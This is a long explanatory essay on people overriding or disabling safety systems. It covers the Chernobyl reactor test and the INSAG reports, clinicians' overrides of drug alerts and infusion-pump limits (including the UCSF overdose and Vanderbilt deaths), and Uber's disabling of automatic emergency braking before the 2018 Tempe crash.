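At Mottarone and Illiopolis, the safety devices that staff disabled would very probably have prevented the deaths. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test for which staff had switched off several protections. An international panel reached a similar conclusion about those protections later that year, but withdrew much of it in 1992.

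The panel was INSAG, a group of nuclear safety specialists who advise the head of the IAEA. Its first account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), was based on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that August. The revision, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), drew on later calculations and two Soviet reports from 1991, one from a commission set up by the Soviet nuclear regulator and the other from a working group that included the reactor's designers.

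### A reactor that could speed up when it boiled

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor in which water boils in more than 1,600 separate tubes running through a stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water carries away heat and absorbs some neutrons.

Reactivity is the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, so bubbles in the tubes of an RBMK raised its reactivity. More power made more steam, which could raise the power further. Fuel also absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter, and at full power this effect outweighed the effect of the steam. But at low power, even a small increase in power produced a lot more steam. According to INSAG-1, the steam effect was stronger below about 20% of full power, so any rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

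Physicists compare reactivity with a threshold called beta, above which the chain reaction can multiply within a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that if steam replaced the water in the core, reactivity would rise by about two beta and then become negative, so the reactor would shut itself down. Later calculations, some done before the accident, put the increase at about five beta, with no reversal.

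Most of the reactor's 211 control rods entered the core from above. Nearly every rod had 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below its neutron-absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when operators raised the rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully because they fitted tightly in their water-filled channels.

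Operators had to keep some control rods in the core as a reserve. They measured this reserve, called the operating reactivity margin, as the extra reactivity that withdrawing every rod would add, expressed as a number of standard rods. They needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods, and had to shut the reactor down immediately at 15. The staff understood the rule as a way of keeping the power evenly spread through a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown also depended on the reserve.

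The margin was also hard to find out. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it from some 4,000 measurements, which took 10 to 15 minutes. No alarm sounded if the margin fell too low.

### The turbine test

If the plant lost its outside power supply, the emergency diesel generators would need time to start. Engineers hoped that a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the pumps until the generators were running. In earlier tests the voltage had dropped too soon, and the plant wanted to try an improved regulator. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, drew up the test programme and was the senior person present that night. The programme called for the reactor to produce 700 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power.

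| Time | Event | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power | 31 |
| 07:10 | Power is at about half | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Staff isolate the emergency cooling; the grid controller asks them to postpone the test | 16.8 at 15:20 |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the power reduction | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power drops unexpectedly from about 500 MW to 30 MW | Unknown |
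| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 MW | Unknown |
| 01:22:30 | The computer records the reactor's condition | About 8, calculated later |
| 01:23:04 | Operators cut off steam to the turbine, and the test begins | |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the shutdown button | |
| 01:23:43 | Signals report high and rapidly growing power | |
| About 01:23:47 | The reactor explodes | |

The margin fell because operators withdrew control rods to compensate for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up after power is reduced. After the power collapsed at 00:28, they had to withdraw still more rods to bring it back to 200 MW, which left nearly all the rods at the top of the core with water beneath their graphite.

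INSAG-1 lists 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers. The authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

### The protections one by one

Staff at Chernobyl could disable some protections by connecting wires between accessible terminals, and the operating procedures allowed this in some circumstances. The table lists the protections at issue. A trip is an automatic shutdown triggered by a particular condition, and the steam drums are the tanks where steam separates from water.

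| What staff did and when | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated the emergency core cooling at 14:00 on 25 April | This broke a safety principle. It played no role before the core broke up, but cooling might have helped afterwards | The chief engineer had authorised it, as the rules allowed, but staff left the cooling off for far too long | None |
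| Blocked the reactor trip on loss of both turbines at 00:43 on 26 April | A key violation, dated to 01:23:04. The trip "would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required the block at such low power, and the trip might well have destroyed the reactor | Probably none, apart from delaying the explosion by 36 seconds |
| Left the trip on low water in the steam drums at −1,100 mm instead of −600 mm | Staff disabled this trip at about 01:19, a serious violation | Staff broke a rule about settings, but the trip still worked at the lower level | None according to INSAG, but this is uncertain |
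| Lowered the steam-pressure limit from 55 to 50 kg/cm² at 00:36 on 26 April | Staff disabled a reactor trip at about 01:19, a serious violation | The regulator's commission found that the rules allowed the change and that this device stopped the turbine, not the reactor | None |

The emergency cooling system never received a signal to start, because its sensors were in the compartments around the large cooling pipes and the tubes burst inside the core. The commission was slightly stricter than INSAG about the bypassing of this system. It thought isolating the whole system had broken one operating rule, even though another let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start.

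INSAG-1 said staff blocked the turbine trip so that they could repeat the test. The corrected time makes this less convincing, because they blocked the trip 40 minutes before the test began. According to the commission, they were about to disconnect the turbine from the grid to measure its vibrations, and disconnecting it would have shut down the reactor if the trip had not been blocked.

The trips for high power and for rapidly growing power remained active throughout. They responded three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button, when the rods were already moving.

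### Why the turbine trip would probably not have saved the reactor

INSAG-1 assumed that an earlier shutdown would have worked. The Soviet experts in Vienna had not mentioned a flaw in the control rods, which Soviet experts first acknowledged at a conference in 1987.

On a shutdown signal, the rods moved down from the top of the core at 0.4 metres a second. Their absorbing parts entered the upper core and reduced reactivity there, but at the bottom the rods' graphite pushed out the 1.25 metres of water beneath it, which took about three seconds. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower core rose. INSAG calls this the positive scram effect.

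The core was so large that its two halves behaved almost like separate reactors, and xenon in the middle separated them further. Power could therefore fall in the upper half without preventing a surge in the lower half, where the extra heat made steam and the steam raised reactivity again. In calculations cited by the commission, total power increased by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. Fuel disintegrated and burst some of the tubes. The space around the core could withstand the failure of only about two tubes at once, so the pressure lifted the heavy cover plate. The plate tore open the remaining tubes, and the rods jammed about halfway down.

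How a shutdown began depended heavily on the margin, as Soviet engineers calculated after the accident:

- With a margin of about 30 rods, the shutdown strongly reduced reactivity.
- With about 15 rods, it reduced reactivity by less than one beta in the first six seconds.
- With 7 rods, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The operating reactivity margin that night was equivalent to about eight control rods. The blocked turbine trip would have inserted the same rods from almost the same positions at 01:23:04 instead of 01:23:40. INSAG-7 therefore no longer treats the trip as a lost chance to save the reactor.

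INSAG wrote only that the trip "might well" have destroyed the reactor. During those 36 seconds four of the eight main pumps slowed down and the flow of water dropped by 10 to 15%, so there was probably a little less steam in the core at the start of the test than at the end. The commission considered the difference negligible, but the calculations were very sensitive to their starting assumptions. In one model, varying the initial distribution of power by 20% changed the power reached after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its starting level. The design institute's own study found the same shift of power to the lower core but concluded that it was too weak to damage the fuel without some further cause. An earlier trip might conceivably have succeeded, but there is no good evidence for the confident claim made in 1986.

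Soviet engineers had discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983, when they started up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core, but nobody made this an operating rule.

### What INSAG still held against the staff

INSAG dropped several other accusations. Before the accident, no rule prohibited running the reactor below 700 MW or using all eight main pumps at once. A faulty control system may have caused the collapse in power at 00:28, which INSAG-1 attributes to an operator's mistake. INSAG had also believed that an operator saw a printout showing the low margin just before the test and carried on anyway. The commission found that the control room never had that figure, which specialists at another plant worked out afterwards from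 a magnetic tape.

INSAG-7 still makes serious criticisms of the staff. They ran the reactor with a margin below 15 rods during the night and, according to the commission, for several hours the previous morning. INSAG accepted that the operators probably did not know the figure during the test. But it thought any responsible crew should have avoided raising almost all the rods to positions from which they could not quickly reduce the power. Raising them that far would have weakened the emergency shutdown even if the rods had been properly designed.

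INSAG most harshly criticized the change to the test. When the operators could not restore the power to 700 MW, they went ahead with the test at 200 MW without first reviewing the plan, although the reactor was in a very different condition from the one intended.

INSAG also criticised the staff for running the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling isolated. According to the report's chronology, the reactor ran at half power for about nine of those hours and at lower levels for the rest. The test had been postponed for reasons unrelated to its requirements, and staff could have restored the cooling while they waited. INSAG saw the isolation as a sign of how lightly the plant treated disabling protections, even though it made no difference to the accident.

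### Dyatlov's reply

Dyatlov spent nearly four years in prison after the accident. He argued in two articles for the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's design was entirely to blame. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but many of his claims can be compared with the plant's records.

In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) argues that the rules allowed what was done with nearly all the disabled protections. INSAG largely agreed a year later. Dyatlov admits that the water-level trip was set incorrectly. He also agrees that plants should never disconnect their emergency cooling, even temporarily, but points out that the explosion at Chernobyl destroyed the cooling system and left nothing for it to cool.

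INSAG-1 describes the shutdown as an attempt to stop a rise in power that had already begun. Dyatlov recalls instead that the control room was quiet and that the crew pressed the button to shut the reactor down as planned for the test. The records fit his account better. They show no alarm for high or rapidly growing power before the crew pressed the button, and the commission found no increase in power during the test up to that point. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button, but it concluded that doing so had started the accident.

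In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) concedes that the operators overlooked the fall in the reactivity margin from 15 rods to eight and so had "7 rods on their conscience", but he argues that this mattered little. By his figures, a change of 25 rods altered the effect of steam on reactivity by 0.5 percentage points, so seven rods altered it by about 0.14 percentage points. The total effect was already 2.5 to 3%.

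The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the margin's effect on the shutdown itself. In the Soviet calculations, the shutdown slightly reduced reactivity at a margin of 15 rods and increased it at 7, so obeying the 15-rod rule might have prevented the explosion. Dyatlov objects that 15 rods did not guarantee safety, and INSAG agrees, because the rods' positions mattered as well as their number. His strongest argument is that no acceptable design would make an emergency shutdown depend on a figure that operators could not readily see.

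Dyatlov also says he had chosen 700 MW only because he expected to check the safety valves at the same time, which would have required a lot of steam. He says he settled for 200 MW because it was enough for the turbine test, and he denies that the crew was unable to go higher. If so, he was not knowingly ignoring a safety limit. But this does not answer INSAG's objection that he changed the plan on the spot with the reactor in an unfamiliar state. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, though nobody had done the calculations to test this.

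The design made the explosion possible, but the crew's decisions to raise the power again and continue the test put the reactor in a state where its shutdown system was dangerous. Both can be causes under the definition European railway investigators use. Dyatlov goes too far in calling the design the "sole reason" for the accident.

### Whether the disabled systems were correct

The turbine trip was correct in that it would have responded as specified and the reactor did need to be shut down. But leaving it active probably would not have protected the reactor, because it would have triggered the same faulty rods. This is the main difference from Three Mile Island, where the emergency cooling would have protected the core if the operators had let it run.

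It is less clear whether the water-level trip mattered. Operators were supposed to switch it by hand to a stricter setting when power was low, but they did not. The water first fell below the stricter level at 00:34, so the correct setting would have shut the reactor down 49 minutes before the test. INSAG believed this would have made no difference. The commission also suspected that any shutdown from about 00:30 would have damaged the core, but said this needed further study. At 00:34 the operators had probably not yet withdrawn all the rods they needed to reach 200 MW, so a shutdown may have been safer then than at 01:23. If the reactor could have been shut down safely at 00:34, leaving the trip on the wrong setting overrode a correct safety system and contributed to the disaster.

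The 15-rod rule could also have prevented the accident, but it was only a written instruction. No equipment detected a low margin, warned the crew or stopped the reactor, so breaking the rule did not override a safety system.

Chernobyl therefore does not fit well among disasters caused by overriding correct safety systems. The crew used the emergency shutdown as intended, and it probably destroyed the reactor.

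The bypasses were still unwise. If a large cooling pipe had broken on the afternoon of 25 April, the core would have had no emergency cooling. After the accident, the Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had prohibited operators from bypassing the emergency shutdown system while an RBMK was at power and had introduced a two-key system for the bypass, although this practice had probably not caused the explosion. They also dealt with the probable cause by replacing the control rods with a design that left no water beneath the graphite, cutting the insertion time to 12 seconds and adding 24 fast-acting safety rods.

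## Clinicians who dismiss drug alerts and infusion-pump limits

Doctors and nurses override safety systems as part of ordinary work, usually without harm, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl faced conditions that most reactor crews never meet. Clinical overrides are common enough that researchers can count them and assess how many were sensible.

### Three places where software checks a drug

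Software first checks a prescription when the doctor enters it. It compares the order with the patient's record and with rules about allergies, interactions between drugs, age, kidney function and normal doses. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears. Some alerts block the screen until the doctor responds, while others are a line of text beside the order.

The second check is an interlock on the ward's computer-controlled dispensing cabinet, which normally releases only drugs that a pharmacist has verified for the patient. Clinicians can override it to get other drugs without waiting for the pharmacist. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* advises hospitals to allow overrides only when the delay would significantly harm the patient.

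Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, provide the third check. A "smart" pump contains a drug library, which lists the dose limits the hospital has chosen for each drug. When the nurse selects a drug and enters a dose, the pump compares the dose with those limits.

If the dose exceeds a soft limit, the nurse sees a warning but can confirm the dose and continue. If it exceeds a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse changes the dose. Nurses can bypass even a hard limit by running the pump in "basic mode", without the drug library.

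Prescribing software can block some orders and let doctors override warnings about others. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a Boston system with three levels of drug-interaction alert. For life-threatening combinations, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could continue after choosing a reason from a list. Alerts about less serious interactions did not interrupt the doctor.

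### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose that 1% of drug orders are dangerous. An alert appears for 95% of the dangerous orders, but also for 10% of the safe ones. For 10,000 orders, the results are:

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| No alert | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The probability that an order with an alert is dangerous is therefore 95 ÷ 1,085, or 8.8%, even though the software catches nearly every dangerous order. Safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a modest error rate among the safe orders produces far more alerts than the dangerous orders do.

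A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right 990 times out of 1,085, or 91% of the time. That doctor will also miss all 95 dangers the software found, so the patients will be no safer than if the hospital had never installed it. Experience may not correct the habit, because a dangerous order does not always cause harm, and any harm may appear later, on somebody else's shift.

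Making the software more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all 100 dangerous orders, the share of real alerts would rise only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Reducing false alerts from 10% to 1% of safe orders would raise it to 49%. The share falls as dangerous orders become rarer. If only one order in 1,000 were dangerous and false alerts stayed at 10%, about one alert in 106 would be real.

Dismissing alerts can be a bad policy even when each one is probably a false alarm. If checking an alert takes one minute, checking all 1,085 takes about 18 hours, or 11 minutes for each real danger. That is little time to spend preventing a serious injury. But doctors check alerts one at a time, and ten out of eleven checks find no real danger.

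### What nurses do with pump alerts

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. All its authors worked for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. On average, there was one alert for every three infusions that used the drug library. The most common alerts warned of a large change in the infusion rate. Users overrode 97.8% of these rate-change alerts and 92.9% of soft-limit alerts.

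The researchers counted about 426,000 "good catches", cases in which somebody changed the settings after an alert. Hard limits accounted for 68% of these but only about 7% of all alerts. This comparison makes hard limits look better than they are, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch. It is also impossible to tell from the records whether the original settings would have harmed anyone, or which of the 3.7 million overrides were sensible. Many probably were, since nurses often raise a dose in steps until it works and already know they are making a large change.

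Some of the doses that hard limits block are extreme. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions at a hospital in Bogotá in 2023. The pumps blocked 5,589 attempts to exceed a hard limit. For the sedative midazolam, the limit was 15 mg an hour and the highest attempt was 200 mg an hour. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the highest attempt was 350 times the limit. These look more like typing errors than medical decisions. However, staff ran a third of the infusions in basic mode, where the limits did not apply.

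In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts from 2014 to 2016 in a neonatal intensive care unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. Staff overrode 79% of the 10,168 alerts about doses above the soft maximum. Many of these doses were only 20 to 50% over it and well below the hard maximum.

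Hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose. The researchers checked 20 of the 160 and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the pump's tubing quickly. At that rate, about 120 of the 160 would have been real errors, though 20 cases is a small sample.

Staff also cancelled or reprogrammed 2,093 infusions after soft-maximum alerts, 13 times as many as the hard limits stopped. These errors were presumably less extreme, and some of the changes may have been unnecessary, but a hospital that kept only its hard limits would lose many chances to correct a dose.

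Melton and colleagues also found that alerts came in clusters. Of the infusions that triggered alerts, half triggered only one, but 17% triggered between four and 34. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of the unit's alerts, including more than 800 for two drugs.

Clusters like this encourage alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. A nurse can reasonably expect that the next alert will probably be false and still read it, but one who has stopped reading alerts can't notice that this dose is 29 times the limit and not 1.3 times.

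### What doctors do with prescribing alerts

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed the records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. They judged only 28 alerts (7.3%) relevant to the patient, which is close to the share of useful alerts in the arithmetic above. They considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

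Doctors responded appropriately to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. Their high overall score came almost entirely from ignoring alerts they were right to ignore. The alerts in the sample were probably worse than average, because the researchers chose 20 drug alerts that doctors frequently overrode.

Studies at the same hospital show how hard it is to count overrides. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, used computer logs from the emergency department and found that doctors had overridden 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. Park and colleagues read the patients' records and got 92.9%. Their choice of alerts explains part of the difference, and the hospital had also changed its alert database. But doctors often dropped an order after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours, which appeared in the logs as obeying the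 alert. At least 155 of the 182 sampled alerts logged as obeyed were overrides.

Results from other hospitals vary widely. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

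Four American studies examined how clinicians respond to drug alerts. One covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) studied inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where reviewers judged 40% of overrides inappropriate, according to the trade site Healthcare Dive. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs and doses for outpatients with weak kidneys. Slight and colleagues studied the second level of the Boston interaction alerts, sampling overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode them most often.

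| Setting | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, several types of alert | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Inpatients, several types of alert (Nanji and colleagues) | 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts | About 60% |
| Outpatients, kidney alerts (Cho and colleagues) | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Primary care, interaction alerts (Slight and colleagues) | 60.2% | 68.2% |

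Frequent false alerts can't fully explain bad overrides. The owners of the Boston primary-care system had already removed many unimportant alerts, and clinicians still overrode most of the rest. Reviewers judged nearly a third of the sampled overrides inappropriate, including some where the alert warned of a drug combination that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

### How reviewers decide that an override was appropriate

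Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, first write criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and their own clinical experience. They then read the patient's record to see whether the override meets the criteria. They may accept an override if, for example, the patient has already taken the two drugs together without trouble or the doctor has promised to monitor the patient.

A clinician's promise to monitor a patient is weak evidence that overriding an alert was appropriate. Slight and colleagues accepted 338 overrides as appropriate, and in 121 of these the clinician had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended". Records showed that the clinician did so in only 43 of the 121 (35.5%). Across all 338, clinicians carried out the intended action in 214. If only those 214 counted as appropriate, the rate of appropriate overrides would fall from 68% to 43%.

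Reviewers can also disagree. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Poly and colleagues found values of 0.79 to 0.97, which indicate very good agreement. In the Seoul study, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate, so its figures are less certain. Even when kappa is high, the reviewers may be consistently applying the wrong criteria.

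The share of overrides that reviewers accept also depends on the quality of the alerts. In intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital, reviewers accepted 27% of the overrides of kidney alerts under the hospital's old record system, and 87.5% after it moved to a commercial one. The hospital had tailored the old alerts carefully, while the new system produced many insignificant ones about potassium and magnesium. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that doctors had become more careful, because they had more alerts that deserved to be ignored.

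### Whether bad overrides harm patients

The Boston intensive-care study is stronger than most because it tracked what happened to patients. There were 24,231 alerts of the types studied. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides, and other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a drug).

There were 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and how sick the patients were, the odds of an event were still about six times higher for inappropriate overrides. In another study of intensive care, limited to alerts about high doses, there were 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

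This is good evidence that the reviewers' judgments had some validity, but it does not show that the overrides caused all of these injuries. Of the 56 events, 52 were only possible drug injuries that might have had another cause. The most common was a change in the heart's electrical rhythm, which some other researchers would not have counted as an injury. One patient had a cardiac arrest, possibly related to an overridden alert, and died a few days later.

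Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the reviewed overrides. If the two rates refer to those cases, about three-quarters of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate, despite the sixfold difference in rates, because there were far more of these overrides and some treatments are risky even when they are the best choice. Preventing every inappropriate override would then have avoided at most about a quarter of the events.

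An earlier intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts had similar results, according to *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. The vast majority of overrides were appropriate and did no harm. The researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after mistaken overrides.

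### Filtering alerts with machine learning

The obvious remedy is to show fewer false alerts. Park and colleagues blame the large number of false alerts in Seoul on fixed rules that did not account for each patient's condition, and they suggest that machine learning might help. The Boston intensive-care researchers also proposed using artificial intelligence to help decide which alerts to show.

Suppose a filter removed 80% of the 990 false alerts in the earlier example but also, by mistake, five of the 95 real ones. Doctors would see 288 alerts instead of 1,085, and nearly one in three would be real. Patients would be safer overall only if doctors then acted on more real alerts than before. If they had previously acted on half of the 95, about 48, they would need to act on at least 54% of the remaining 90.

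Choosing the filter's training data is a harder problem. Hospitals have huge records of which alerts doctors overrode, but a filter trained to hide the alerts that doctors would probably override could hide the same real dangers that tired doctors dismiss. In Seoul, 7% of the alerts that the logs classed as overridden were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those classed as obeyed, so an override was almost no evidence that an alert was unimportant. Expert judgments or patients' outcomes would be better training data, but they take much more work to collect, and the kappa values from Seoul show that experts don't always agree.

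### The antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013 the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of the one he was supposed to take. He had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and was in the hospital for a routine colonoscopy.

Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). A pharmacist had asked the doctor to re-enter the order so that it matched the 160 mg tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the order form was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, 38.6 kg, to get a dose of more than 6,000 mg.

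The doctor dismissed an overdose alert. The signed order went back to the pharmacy, where the pharmacist also dismissed an alert, and a robot dispensed the tablets. Wachter points out that a person counting out the pills might have noticed something wrong (Ophthalmology Business, 2017).

The nurse had given this drug before only as a liquid or into a vein. The number of tablets seemed odd to the nurse, but the barcode scanner confirmed it. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse later told Wachter about thinking "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills".

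Just after midnight the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He later had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

The doctor and the pharmacist overrode a correct alert, whereas the nurse followed a barcode system that confirmed the wrong dose. A barcode check compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, so it can catch a wrong drug or a wrong patient, but not an error in the order itself. The nurse also took the doctor's and pharmacist's approvals as evidence that the dose was right, but they were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because neither had taken in the alert.

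UCSF could have set a maximum dose above which the software would refuse orders, but had decided against it because some of its patients had rare diseases or were taking part in research and might need unusually high doses. This is a fair objection to a strict limit, but a much weaker one to a limit of, say, ten times the normal maximum, which would have blocked this order and very few legitimate ones. Hard stops on prescriptions can still cause harm, as a randomized trial of a drug alert that was nearly impossible to override showed.

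### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was about to have a scan. She had been admitted with bleeding in the brain and was improving. Because she was claustrophobic, a doctor ordered a small dose of the sedative Versed. The order reached the dispensing cabinet at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later.

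RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who went to fetch the drug, was training a new colleague and talking to them at the cabinet. Vaught opened Murphey's list and typed "VE". Nothing appeared, because the cabinet searched by generic name by default, and Versed's generic name is midazolam. Vaught switched to override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug offered, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

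The Institute for Safe Medication Practices describes several further warnings that Vaught missed:

- A red box on the cabinet's screen said that the drug should be linked to an urgent order.
- The vial contained powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the label but not the name on the front.
- The metal band around the vial's top carried the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT".

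Vaught injected the drug and left for another task. A technician could see Murphey on camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. About 25 to 30 minutes after the injection, a staff member found her unresponsive. A team restarted her heart, but her brain had been without oxygen for too long, and she died the next day.

The cabinet's restriction was correct in the most important respect, because without the override the cabinet would not have released vecuronium for this patient. The right drug had been available for ten minutes under its other name, but the empty search result did not explain any of this. The dispatcher at Bad Aibling had faced a similar problem with a signal that would not clear. In both cases, the equipment blocked an action without showing why, and the user assumed it was faulty.

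Vaught had reasons to expect faults. The hospital was changing its record system, and Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* reports Vaught's statement that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. Vaught, whom a jury later convicted over the death, had an obvious interest in describing overrides as routine. But KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a prosecution witness, a former Vanderbilt nurse, confirmed that all nurses were having delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to avoid them. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that such overrides were widespread.

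A naming problem caused the empty search, but after dozens of overrides for technical delays, an override seemed normal and Vaught treated the problem as another delay. Vaught wanted one drug that a pharmacist had already approved, but the override gave access to a long list that included vecuronium, one of the most dangerous drugs on the ward. The hospital could not simply remove vecuronium from that list, because doctors may need it immediately when they put a patient on a ventilator in an emergency.

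Vanderbilt's plan of correction, published in the US Medicare agency CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), tightened the hospital's rules for monitoring patients after they receive high-risk drugs. Monitoring might have saved Murphey even after the mix-up, because patients can survive vecuronium if someone notices in time and ventilates them.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices also asked makers of drug-dispensing cabinets to require at least five letters in a search, or as many as it takes to isolate one drug. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death* (2026) reports that the two largest manufacturers have since updated their machines to require more than two letters. A third letter would have separated these two drugs, since Versed begins with "VER" and vecuronium with "VEC".

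## Uber's replacement of automatic braking with a human backup driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had bypassed the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which left a backup driver as the last protection. The driver had not dismissed a warning, unlike the doctor in the San Francisco antibiotic overdose, but was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.

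### Two systems in one car

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90. Its factory safety system, City Safety, used radar and a camera to look for obstacles ahead. It warned the driver of an impending collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists and prevent or soften collisions with them at speeds up to 43 mph.

Uber had added an experimental driving system with eight radars, a set of cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. This system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph. The backup driver had to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency.

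City Safety worked normally when a person drove the car and switched off when Uber's system took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to arrange this. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), both companies gave two reasons why the systems could not run together:

- Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals.
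- The car's brake module could not rank competing commands if both systems told it to brake.

Uber solved both of these engineering problems within nine months of the crash by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances. It could presumably have done this before testing on public roads. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so switching it off did not violate them, and Arizona did not ask companies to apply for permission to test.

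### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down towards the phone. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
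| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering round her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The driver looks up. |
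| 0.2 | The suppression ends. An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel, which disengages Uber's system. |
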